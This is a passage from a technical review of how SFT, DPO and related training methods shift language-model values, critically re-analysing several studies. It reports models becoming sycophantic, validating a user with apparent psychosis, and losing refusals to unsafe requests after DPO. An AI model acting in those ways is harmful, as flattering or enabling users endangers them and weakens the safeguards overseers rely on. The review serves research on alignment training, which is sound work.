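A second reason may be that annotators showed no clear preference for or against most values. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) combined four preference datasets, including these two, and had a language model list the values that each answer expressed. For 15 values, they counted the pairs in which only one answer expressed the value. Empathy appeared only in the chosen answer 31,157 times and only in the rejected answer 35,352 times. Across all 15 values, annotators chose the answer that expressed the value in 48% of about 212,000 cases. They clearly preferred answers without the value only for violence and deception, where they chose the answer that expressed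 it 36% and 38% of the time.

A model can therefore learn almost nothing about values even from pairs with a large value gap, because the pairs contradict each other. As the theory predicts, a DPO model stays where the reference model was when votes are evenly split. These contradictions need not reflect disagreement between people, since the same person may want empathy after a bereavement but not in a bug report. Some are probably labelling errors, which would pull the figure towards 50%. Human annotators who checked a sample confirmed the value in about 77% of answers, but in only 38% for empathy.

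Other preference datasets do change values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) follows Olmo 3 7B through each stage of its developers' own training. It ranks 265 values by how often they won in 43,960 queries, each involving an implicit choice between two values. The ranking changed most during SFT and DPO, and hardly at all during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT raised safety-related values, and DPO lowered them again.

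Values rise and fall together partly because the model changes how often it refuses, and a refusal counts in favor of many safety values at once. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of queries designed to avoid refusals. Values still tended to move together, though less strongly.

They also give an example of contradictory training data. After DPO, Olmo validated the beliefs of a user with signs of psychosis. In the training pair that contributed most to this behaviour, a compliant answer was labelled as preferred over a refusal, but in the pair that contributed least, the refusal was preferred. As Sun and colleagues point out, finding the most influential pair doesn't explain why the opposing pairs failed to override it. Compliance may have had a small majority in the data that DPO exaggerated, but they didn't test this.

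### A test with supporting and opposing answers

To test whether the small value gap was the cause, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large gap. They took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B write one supporting and one opposing answer to each. They always labeled the supporting answer as the chosen one in one set of runs, then swapped the labels in the other and kept everything else the same.

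The table shows how much more often the model took the favored stance after training, averaged over the 11 topics.

| Starting model | Favored stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | opposition | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B after WildChat | support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 4B after WildChat | opposition | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
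| After Alpaca | support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| After Alpaca | opposition | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

(The paper prints identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca. At least one of the two sets must be wrong, so the last two rows could belong to either model.)

The DPO results fit the value-gap explanation well. On immigration, training on UltraFeedback had changed no stance by more than 0.12, while training on the synthetic pairs moved the Llama model 0.53 towards support or 0.46 towards opposition, depending on how the pairs were labelled.

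Bhatia and colleagues also say that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already leans towards and shifts it only partway towards others. The Qwen results agree, but the Llama results don't. Llama moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support, and on abortion the opposing share rose by 0.90, so opposition must have become the dominant stance. (Their text reports the 0.46 on immigration as a change in support, but according to the full results it is the change in opposition.)

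They attribute the partial shifts to DPO's gradient, which they say is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen answer a high probability. But at the start of training, every pair has the same weight in the gradient, whatever the reference model's probabilities. A simpler explanation is that the same increase in log-odds raises the probability of a rare stance by less. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 5% only to 28%.

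PPO barely changed the model's stance after fine-tuning on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, but the penalty can't fully explain it, because PPO with the same penalty moved the Alpaca model 0.36 towards opposition, further than DPO did. PPO learns only from answers the model produces, and the WildChat model mostly produced neutral ones. The reward model was trained on pairs of supporting and opposing answers, so it had little basis for scoring a neutral answer below either. The Alpaca model gave supporting or opposing answers more often, so PPO had more answers that the reward model could tell apart.

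SimPO moved both WildChat models towards support but never towards opposition. Bhatia and colleagues attribute its modest effects to its margin, since a pair has little further effect on training once the chosen answer is far enough ahead. But changing the margin made little difference. On climate change, the synthetic pairs raised support slightly less than UltraFeedback had (0.24 against 0.27), even though the value gap was much larger. This may be because the synthetic dataset is less than a sixth of the size.

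A more basic problem with ranking the three algorithms is that DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as that of PPO and SimPO, because Bhatia and colleagues took the settings for each one from earlier work. Equal rates wouldn't necessarily have been fairer, since the best learning rate varies between methods. But the experiment can't show how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its loss rather than from its learning rate.

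The measurements for racism may be unreliable. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, PPO with labels favoring opposition lowered support for racism by 0.28, so GPT-4o must have rated at least 28% of the pre-PPO answers as supporting racism. It seems more likely that GPT-4o counted some anti-racist answers as "supporting" the topic than that the model endorsed racism that often. DPO lowered support for racism by 0.24 even with labels favoring support.

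### Which way does β work?

Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β keeps a DPO model closer to the reference model, while a larger β allows bigger changes. This reverses the standard reading, in which a larger β keeps the model closer because the best change in log-odds is the margin divided by β. They describe PPO's β in the standard way.

The paper cites a test with several values of β on three topics as confirmation of its statement about DPO. A larger β can cause more drift in a short run, because DPO's initial gradient is proportional to β. In the one-logit model with unanimous labels and a step size of 0.1, a run with β = 1 drifts further than one with β = 0.1 for roughly the first 1,000 steps, after which its total drift remains smaller. The synthetic runs lasted just under 900 steps. However, common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient, which would remove most of this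 early difference. The statement is either a mistake or a description of short runs, and a developer who wants DPO to change a model's values should normally lower β.

### Training on one value shifts others

Bhatia and colleagues trained on all 11 topics together. Training on one value at a time can reveal side effects. Arora and colleagues did this with DPO on eight versions of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo. For each of their 15 values, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the value. If that answer was the rejected one, they swapped the labels so that the answer expressing the value was always preferred. This removed the contradiction in the original data.

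They then had the models respond to 6,360 prompts on political issues and counted the values in the responses. Training on a value made the models express it more often, along with related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer. Training on each of the 15 values made their language more human-like, and the models became more validating and sycophantic.

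An effect that appears with all 15 values may have little to do with any particular value. It could come from the preference data in general, or from the swapped labels, which rewarded answers that annotators had judged worse. The datasets also ranged from 637 pairs for violence to about 66,500 for empathy. Because the same language model identified the values in both the training data and the results, any quirk in how it identifies empathy would affect both.

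Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with many more values, using SFT as well as DPO. Their 66 values come from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. One is to help users with legal but risky choices that mainly affect themselves, which would cover the start-up question. They trained two Olmo 3 and two Qwen 3 base models on one value at a time, then tested every model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict.

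They measure side effects by how much training on one value changes the share of scenarios in which the model follows another. If that share rises, the score is the fraction of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed, so a rise from 60% to 70% scores 0.25. If it falls, the score is the proportion lost, as a negative number, so a drop from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

The average score for the value a model was trained on ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and method. Training also had smaller but substantial effects on other values. With DPO on Qwen 3 8B, the target value scored 0.33 on average, while other values moved by an average of 0.18 in either direction. In the worst case, a model lost 79% of its adherence to a value that its training data hadn't targeted.

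Descriptions of the values barely predicted these side effects. The similarity of two descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the change in adherence to one value after training on the other. Liu and colleagues made better predictions by comparing a model's internal activations on answers that follow a value with its activations on answers that violate it. The difference gives a direction for each value, called a persona vector. Methods based on activations reached a correlation of about 0.45. Two values with compatible descriptions can therefore still interfere in training, so a developer could create a conflict without noticing.

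The side effects also differed between SFT and DPO. Two models trained with the same method had very similar patterns of side effects, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 even between Olmo and Qwen. The correlations between an SFT model and a DPO model were only 0.58 to 0.69. This gap could be explained by the loss, the data or the starting point, since the two methods differed in all three. SFT started from the base model, while DPO started from a model that had already been through value-neutral SFT.

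### Six values at once

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues picked 64 sets of six values and trained one Qwen 3 8B model on each set, using DPO with 2,000 pairs per value. They defined a set's coherence as the average similarity between its persona vectors, and expected more coherent sets to produce more robust models.

To test robustness, they first asked each model to respond to 300 scenarios normally. They then repeated the scenarios with a reply already in the conversation that violated one of the model's target values, followed by the user's request to hear more. A robust model would return to its values instead of continuing to violate them. Coherence had a rank correlation of 0.43 with robustness. With similarity based on descriptions, the correlation was 0.12 and could easily be due to chance.

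This is moderate evidence that values which fit together are easier to train in a lasting way, but the amount of training on each value could also explain the result. If the six values in a coherent set are nearly the same, the model in effect trains on one value with up to 12,000 pairs, while a model with six unrelated values has 2,000 pairs for each. Liu and colleagues adjust for how well each model followed its values initially, but more training on a value might also make it harder to dislodge.

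The experiment also provides little evidence about contradictory training signals. Low coherence means that the persona vectors point in different directions, but most values that differ don't contradict each other. Being concise and being kind to third parties, for instance, rarely require incompatible answers. Values that do clash may clash only on certain requests. Respecting a user's risky choice and declining to enable self-destructive behaviour lead to compatible answers about most start-ups, but not about a user's third attempt to gamble away borrowed money. Liu and colleagues also kept only one pair of answers per prompt to avoid conflicting signals. They used only DPO on sets of values, so the experiment can't show whether SFT on the same values would have been less robust.

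### Does the loss or the data decide?

In these experiments, the direction in which a model's values moved depended mostly on the data. Swapping the labels on the synthetic pairs made DPO push the model towards opposition instead of support, with the same prompts, answers and loss. Replacing WildChat with Alpaca changed what the model learned from SFT, again with the same loss.

It is harder to tell why the values move as far as they do. PPO, DPO and SimPO gave very different results on the same pairs, which Bhatia and colleagues take as evidence that the algorithm matters. That is probably true in practice. But the labels for each topic were unanimous, so SFT on the chosen answers, DPO and SimPO would all eventually make the model favor the chosen stance as strongly as it can. The differences between DPO and SimPO in these runs therefore reflect how far training got, which depends on the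 learning rate and the number of steps as well as the loss.

The same caution applies to the claim that SFT is the main source of a model's values. In these experiments, SFT came first and trained base models that had never learned to answer as an assistant. WildChat also provided four times as many examples as either preference dataset, and the learning rate was twice that of DPO and 40 times that of PPO. Developers often train in this order, so the finding may describe ordinary practice well, but it doesn't show that the SFT loss teaches values better than a preference loss.

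Bhatia and colleagues could have tested this by running SFT on the 9,453 supporting answers and comparing the result with DPO on the same prompts. To test contradictory signals, they could have marked the supporting answer as chosen in 70% of the pairs and the opposing answer as chosen in the other 30%, then trained one model with SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the pairs. If the theory is right, only DPO, with a low β and enough training, would nearly eliminate the minority stance.

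## Measurements of response probabilities during training

Bhatia and colleagues measured a model's stance by sampling answers and classifying them. A more direct method is to measure the probability that the model assigns to an existing answer. Researchers feed the answer to the model and record the probability it gives to each actual next token. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the answer's log-probability. Repeating this during training for the chosen and rejected answers in a preference dataset gives a log-probability curve for each group. The method needs no classifier, and it detects changes in answers too rare to appear in a sample.

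Whole responses have very low log-probabilities because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. A 100-token answer with a typical probability of 27% per token has a log-probability of about −131, so the model will practically never produce that exact text. Each log-probability also describes only one wording of a view, which the model could express in other ways.

### Training on chosen answers also raises rejected ones

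Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) ran a small pilot in the paper that introduced the ORPO objective. They fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers. Both rose together, and some rejected answers became more probable than the chosen ones.

They attribute the rise to the cross-entropy loss, which they say doesn't directly penalize tokens outside the training answer. That isn't quite right, since SFT does lower the probability of other tokens, though it doesn't single out the rejected answer. The rejected answer probably becomes more likely because it resembles the training answer. Both are an assistant's replies to the same user, with similar phrases and tone, and a base model like OPT has to learn that such replies are likely.

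Suppose a cautious and a bold answer to the start-up question are each ten tokens long and differ in only one. Every token starts with a probability of 0.5. Training on the cautious answer raises the probability of each of its tokens to 0.8 and lowers that of the bold answer's differing token to 0.2. The bold answer's log-probability still rises from −6.9 to −3.6, which makes it about 27 times as likely as before. But the odds between the two answers shift from even to 4 to 1 in favor of the cautious one.

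The curve for rejected answers can therefore rise even when the model is learning the chosen value. The gap between this curve and the one for chosen answers is more informative, and it stayed small in the pilot. The small gap may be due as much to HH-RLHF as to SFT, because many pairs in that dataset differ little in the values they express.

Hong and colleagues repeated the measurement with ORPO, which adds a comparison term to the SFT loss. The probability of the chosen answers rose about as much as before, while that of the rejected answers fell. So a penalty separates the two probabilities, as expected, but the curves don't show whether the model's values changed.

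### How an update on one answer moves others

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked many more kinds of text. Besides the chosen and rejected answers, they tested rewordings, answers to other questions and strings of scrambled words. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, and measured log-probabilities for 500 of the prompts every 25 updates.

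Under SFT, the rejected answers became slightly more likely at first and then less likely as training continued. The ORPO pilot may have captured only the first phase, although it used a different model.

Ren and Sutherland explain the pattern by breaking the effect of one update on another answer into three factors. The first is the gradient, the model's prediction minus the label. The second is the similarity of the two texts, measured by how much the network's outputs for them depend on the same parameters. The third converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Early in training the gradient is large, so each update also raises the probability of similar answers. As the model fits the chosen answers, this effect shrinks, and the downward pressure on all other answers outweighs it.

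The results for their other texts fit this account. Scrambled versions of the chosen answers, which have little in common with normal English, became less likely from the start. Chosen answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even when the model saw them after the wrong question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from another.

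They found that, by their measure, ChatGPT's answers were all very similar to each other, regardless of meaning. This matters particularly for value conflicts because a single model wrote both the supporting and the opposing answers in the synthetic dataset of Bhatia and colleagues. SFT on the supporting answers could therefore make the opposing ones more likely at first, simply because they share a style. Someone who looked only at the log-probabilities might conclude that SFT was teaching both stances.

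### Where the probability goes under DPO

During DPO, by contrast, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely. The probabilities of the rejected answers fell faster, so the gap grew, as the loss requires. The rewordings and other answers that Ren and Sutherland tracked also became less likely. The decline was worse after longer SFT.

Since probabilities sum to one, the probability of other outputs had to rise. DPO made the model more confident in the tokens it already favored. At each position of the chosen answer, the model has a most probable token, which may differ from the one in the text. The summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For a 100-token answer, that would mean the top token's typical probability went from 32% to 53%. Under SFT, the log-probability of the chosen answers had risen more slowly, from −130 to −90.

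Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Suppose the model gives a cautious answer a probability of 60%, a sensible bold answer 35% and a reckless one 5%, and each answer is a single token with its own logit. A training step that penalizes only the reckless answer lowers its logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its probability. With a step size of 1, the logits change by +0.6, +0.35 and −0.95, and the new probabilities are about 68%, 31% and 1%, so the sensible bold answer becomes less likely even though the step didn't penalize it.

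In DPO, the upward push on the chosen answer can cancel this effect, as in the earlier calculation with one logit per answer. Longer answers diverge after a few words, after which the two pushes apply in different contexts and no longer cancel exactly.

The squeeze is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is common when the model being trained didn't write the answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly traces the effect in models that process images and text to "easy negatives". These are rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones but that still contribute a large gradient.

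This suggests that, on questions of value, DPO could entrench whichever stance the model starts with, as well as exaggerate the majority in the votes. But Ren and Sutherland's evidence concerns top tokens. They didn't measure stances, and a model can become more confident in its phrasing without changing its advice.

Their unexpected remedy was to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones would be less unlikely. This is in effect pooled SFT, although most of the pairs probably differed more in quality or style than in values. The table shows how often two judges preferred the resulting model to one whose SFT used only chosen answers.

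| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on rejected answers made the model slightly worse at first, then better once DPO had lowered the probability of those answers again. The size of the gain varies by judge, and by Claude's verdicts it is modest at two and six epochs. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that SFT on contradictory answers only does damage, since it seems to have helped as preparation for DPO.

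### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preference loss falls but the chosen answers become less likely on average. The paper calls this displacement benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

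In their simplest experiment, a model uses a single token to agree or disagree with a statement. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

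This can't happen if every answer has its own logit. In a real network, each token has an output vector, and its logit measures how well that vector matches the network's internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they share.

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how "Yes" can win. Let the first number stand for affirmation and the second for how plain a reply is:

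| Token | Vector | Change in logit per step |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | +1.5 |
| Never | (−1.5, −1) | −2.75 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +2.5 |

"No" minus "Never" is (0.5, 2), and the last column shows how well each vector matches that direction. "Never" is the stronger negation, so moving away from it also moves towards affirmation. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", three steps in that direction leave about 30% on "No" and 70% on "Yes". The DPO loss falls throughout because the probability of "No" keeps rising relative to that of "Never". Yin and colleagues proved that the DPO loss permits solutions of this kind, and these experiments show that training can reach them.

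For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES from the network's internal vectors. The score is the inner product of the chosen answer's summed vectors and the rejected answer's summed vectors, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, and in groups with low scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the fall. Shared wording may explain why SFT raises the probability of both answers, but displacement under DPO depends on how the network represents them.

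In their analysis, the probability of a chosen answer falls further if the same answer is rejected for other prompts. For example, "Stay in your job" might be chosen for a user with a mortgage and rejected for a user with savings. Unless the network represents the two prompts very differently, training on one comparison partly undoes the effect of training on the other.

### A loss of refusals without a conflict of values

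A larger experiment by Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement can change a model's values. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. The training instead lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. The two answers in these pairs were close in meaning, like "No" and "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of refusals in general, and compliant answers became more likely.

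This complicates Bhatia and colleagues' explanation that ordinary preference data causes little drift because its value gap is small. In most pairs here, either both responses refused or neither did, yet one model's refusal rate more than halved. When the value gap is small, the labels don't consistently push the model toward or away from a value, but the value can still change. However, the unsafe requests were an unusually hard case. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may be mostly benign in that setting.

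Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length) solved the problem, and refusal rates rose. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. Models trained with DPO can therefore learn more easily from two opposite answers than from two that agree, provided that the labels consistently favor one side.

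### Adding an SFT term

The usual remedy for displacement is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, with a weight α:

DPO loss − α ln π(chosen)

The extra term directly penalizes any fall in the chosen answer's probability. In the invented example, it would counteract the shift from "No" to "Yes". Razin and colleagues found that the term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

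On contradictory votes, the term has a second effect. Take the 70/30 vote on the start-up question, an even reference model and β = 0.1. If *z* is the log-odds of caution, the combined loss is smallest where

β(σ(β*z*) − 0.7) + α(σ(*z*) − 0.7) = 0

Without the SFT term, the model gives cautious advice 99.98% of the time. This falls to 85.6% with α = 0.1 and 71.8% with α = 1, so the SFT term restores much of the minority view that DPO would have eliminated. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the 30 bold votes were mistakes. The right weight α also depends on β, which scales DPO's gradient but not SFT's, so a weight that works well in one setup may be far too large or small in another.

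Training can keep the chosen answer's probability high without making it higher than the rejected answer's. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* that after DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in only 55.9% of test pairs. Differences in length between the answers may partly explain this.

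They attribute the problem to the reference model. DPO's gradient for a pair shrinks once the model favors the chosen answer more than the reference model did, even if it still favors the rejected answer overall. Their fix, which treats the reference model as neutral on every pair where the reference model prefers the rejected answer, raised the figure to 60.4%. If the reference model gave cautious advice on the start-up question only 10% of the time, ordinary DPO on the 70/30 vote at β = 1 would raise that to 20.6%, while the modified loss would raise it to about 60%.

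Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers. They report that better chosen answers consistently improved the results, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. In theory, if β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the DPO optimum is the distribution of the chosen answers, which is also the optimum for SFT.

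However, according to one of their theorems, DPO leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if the answer can't appear in the comparisons. The probability of "Yes" rose after training on "No" and "Never", so this doesn't hold for real networks. The rejected answer may have little effect on average quality but a large effect on where the remaining probability goes.

### Measuring conflict between gradients

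Log-probabilities show the outcome of conflicting updates. Researchers can also measure the conflict directly by computing the gradient for each of two objectives and taking the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures the cosine similarity between the gradients of a user's fine-tuning data and those of a separate safety objective. The similarity was 0.02 when the user's data contained no harmful examples, and it fell in steps to −0.16 as the harmful share increased. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports that task and safety gradients oppose each other in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps.

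A cosine of −0.16 can be meaningful in a space with billions of dimensions, where almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006 between training gradients and the direction that would undo alignment, even where the two were significantly correlated. Restricting the calculation to the parameters that alignment training had changed most raised the cosine from 0.029 to 0.119 in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A single figure for the whole network can also hide local conflicts, so *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) computes a separate score for each attention head, a small component that combines information from different positions in the text.

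These measurements compare safety with a task or with general usefulness, rather than one value with its opposite. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes closer by comparing SFT gradients from 400 aligned and 400 misaligned coding examples. One could compare cautious and bold answers in the same way. But the method subtracts the mean from each column of the similarity matrix, which can make two groups look opposed when their gradients only differ. Showing a real conflict would require the cosine similarities from before this subtraction.

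The one-logit model suggests that such a test would find a cosine of −1 between the cautious and bold gradients when there are no descriptors. In the model with a general tendency *a* and a descriptor weight *b*, the cosine is 0 at the start of training because the gradients oppose each other on *a* and agree on *b*. Real answers also share grammar and tone, which would raise the cosine early in training.

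The timing of the measurement would also matter, because at the optimum of pooled SFT the average gradients of the two sides balance and so must point in opposite directions, whatever the size of the network. A cosine of −1 between them at that stage would be a sign that training had finished rather than failed.

Some methods respond to a negative cosine by removing the part of one gradient that opposes the other. *NeuronGuard* picks at random which of the two to correct. The correction can help when two objectives conflict only in part. But if the gradients are exactly opposed, it removes one of them entirely, and choosing at random gives half the ordinary update on average. The model would still end up giving cautious advice 70% of the time, but it would take longer to get there.

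## Benchmark comparisons with supervised fine-tuning as the baseline

To test whether preference training beats SFT, researchers usually take two copies of a model and a dataset of contrastive pairs. They train one copy with SFT on the chosen answers and the other with a method such as DPO on the full pairs. Both models then answer new prompts, and a judge, often GPT-4, compares their answers with each other or with those of a third model. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Some studies instead measure a single property, such as the share of harmful answers.

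In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline on dialogue. Their DPO run started from a model like the SFT baseline, so in effect they compared a model before and after DPO. A win for DPO in that comparison means that it improved a model that had already had SFT, but not that it would have done better than SFT if used instead of it.

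### What the preference labels add

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, tried DPO both after SFT and instead of it. They wanted to reduce harmful answers in six languages without making the model less useful. They started with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that could already follow instructions. Their main training set had 35,457 contrastive pairs. About 15% concerned harmful requests, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, mostly in translation. GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair and later judged the trained models.

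The comparison also included a useful control, SFT on an answer picked at random from each pair. This control uses the same prompts and answers but ignores the preference labels.

| Training | Harmful answers | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | – |
| SFT on random answers | 21.0% | 58.8% |
| SFT on chosen answers | 13.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO alone | 22.4% | 48.0% |
| SFT on chosen answers, then DPO | 14.2% | 71.0% |

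SFT on chosen answers reduced the share of harmful answers by 17.7 points. The control, which used no labels, reduced it by 10.3 points, so more than half of the benefit came from training on this material rather than from the labels. Most of the rejected answers were presumably harmless too, since capable assistants had written them.

The control also shows what SFT would do with extremely contradictory labels. If annotators had split evenly on every pair, the "chosen" answer would have been random, and SFT on chosen responses would have been the same as the control. It would still have cut harmful answers by a third. In theory, DPO would have stayed near its starting model, but Aakanksha and colleagues didn't test it with random labels.

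Even with the real labels, DPO alone did worse than SFT with none. (Its win rate of 48% doesn't mean that it lost to the starting model, because GPT-4 could declare a tie.)

DPO after SFT had the highest win rate, and Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that it offers the best balance between safety and usefulness, although its lead of 3.6 points over SFT is only about twice the standard error, even if we treat the 1,200 comparisons as independent. The model also gave harmful answers slightly more often than after SFT alone. Human raters judged about twice as many answers harmful as GPT-4 did, but they ranked the models in the same order, with 25.6% harmful answers after SFT and 30.5% after SFT and DPO. Translation into other languages got worse, with a score of 25.7 compared with 29.5 after SFT and 32.3 before any training.

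In one variation, the harmful requests in the training data covered only "local" harms, which depend on a particular culture or history. Adding DPO after SFT then reduced the share of harmful answers from about 11% to about 8%. The value of adding DPO therefore seems to depend on the training mixture, though it isn't obvious why.

### The quality of the chosen answers

Pan and colleagues also improved both the chosen and rejected answers while keeping the difference in quality between them constant. This gave better results, which they use to support their view that good chosen answers matter most for DPO. Developers often try to increase the contrast between the two answers. According to Pan and colleagues, this works mainly because it tends to improve the chosen answer.

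Their theory makes the link to SFT explicit. Let π₊ and π₋ be the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, and π₀ the reference model. The DPO optimum is then proportional to

π₀(*y* | *x*) [π₊(*y* | *x*)/π₋(*y* | *x*)]^(1/β)

while SFT on chosen responses ends at π₊. At β = 1, the two differ only to the extent that the rejected answers differ from what the reference model would write. Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the model keeps generating new rejected ones, and find that it essentially reduces to SFT.

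But the rejected answers matter much more in the formula when β is small. Suppose an answer makes up 2% of the chosen answers and 1% of the rejected ones. Relative to the reference model, its weight doubles at β = 1 but increases 1,024-fold at β = 0.1. If it also made up 2% of the rejected answers, its weight wouldn't change.

The formula also assumes that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair are independent. In the 100 comparisons about the start-up, the rejected answer is always the opposite of the chosen one. With an even reference model and β = 1, the formula gives 84.5% cautious answers, but the correct optimum is 70%.

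In the multilingual study's control, picking the better answer lowered harm by a further 7.4 points without any contrastive training, which fits the view that the chosen answers matter most. Those answers often came from a stronger model, Cohere's Command R+. For example, GPT-4 preferred Command R+'s answers to translated answers in 74% of the general-purpose French pairs. SFT on the chosen answers therefore largely meant imitating Command R+, which is a good way to improve a smaller model regardless of what values the labels reflect.

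### DPO after SFT in small models

Two studies of much smaller models also tested both arrangements. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained OPT-350M on HH-RLHF and used a reward model to judge whether its answers were helpful or harmless. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They used 283,011 training examples, with the correct label as the chosen answer for DPO and the wrong label as the rejected one.

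| Measure | Untrained | SFT | DPO alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers (Pant) | 22% | 56% | 46% | 66% |
| Harmless answers (Pant) | 42% | 48% | 36% | 44% |
| Correct labels (Feng and Yang) | – | 89.87% | 89.46% | 90.05% |

Pant writes in the abstract that the combination did best on every metric, but SFT alone scored higher on harmlessness. Each percentage is based on only 50 prompts, so SFT's lead is a difference of two answers, and the standard error of each percentage is about 7 points. The large improvements in helpfulness over the untrained model are probably real, but most of the differences between the trained models could be due to chance.

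DPO was also at a disadvantage in this study. Because of limited hardware, Pant gave it one pass through the data with LoRA, while SFT had two passes. Pant acknowledges this and suggests that DPO might overtake SFT with cleaner data and more training, but the results can't show whether it would.

Feng and Yang trained with SFT and DPO for ten passes each and found almost no difference. They suggest that the two training signals are similar when a task has one correct and one incorrect label. The losses are nearly the same. If *z* is the log-odds of the correct label, the SFT loss is −ln σ(*z*) and the DPO loss, which they write without a reference model, is −ln σ(β*z*). Both push *z* upwards without limit when the labels are consistent, so accuracy should end up about the same.

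If the labels were split 70/30, DPO at their β of 0.2 would give the majority label a probability of 98.6%, compared with 70% for SFT. Accuracy would not reflect this difference, because both models would favor the same label.

Adding DPO to SFT improved the result by 0.18 points, based on one run of each strategy. When Feng and Yang searched for good DPO settings, the model trained with the same starting point, learning rate and β scored 89.75%, slightly below SFT alone. They also trained the model to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, using the original lines as chosen answers and the model's own attempts as rejected ones. DPO increased the overlap with the original text by 0.19 and 0.28 points with two ways of building the pairs, and not at all with a third. Scores from repeated sampling of one SFT model had a standard deviation of 0.28, so these gains are small at best.

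### Code completion and emotional tone

DPO can also leave a model worse than it was before training. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop small coding models from inventing methods, parameters, variables and imports. They removed short passages from real programs and used the original code as the chosen answers. For the rejected answers, GPT-5 models introduced a plausible error, such as a method name that doesn't exist. They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the same 100,000 pairs with each of three methods.

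The table shows how often the models reproduced the missing code exactly on Delulu, a benchmark with 1,950 such gaps.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.9% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 13.3% |
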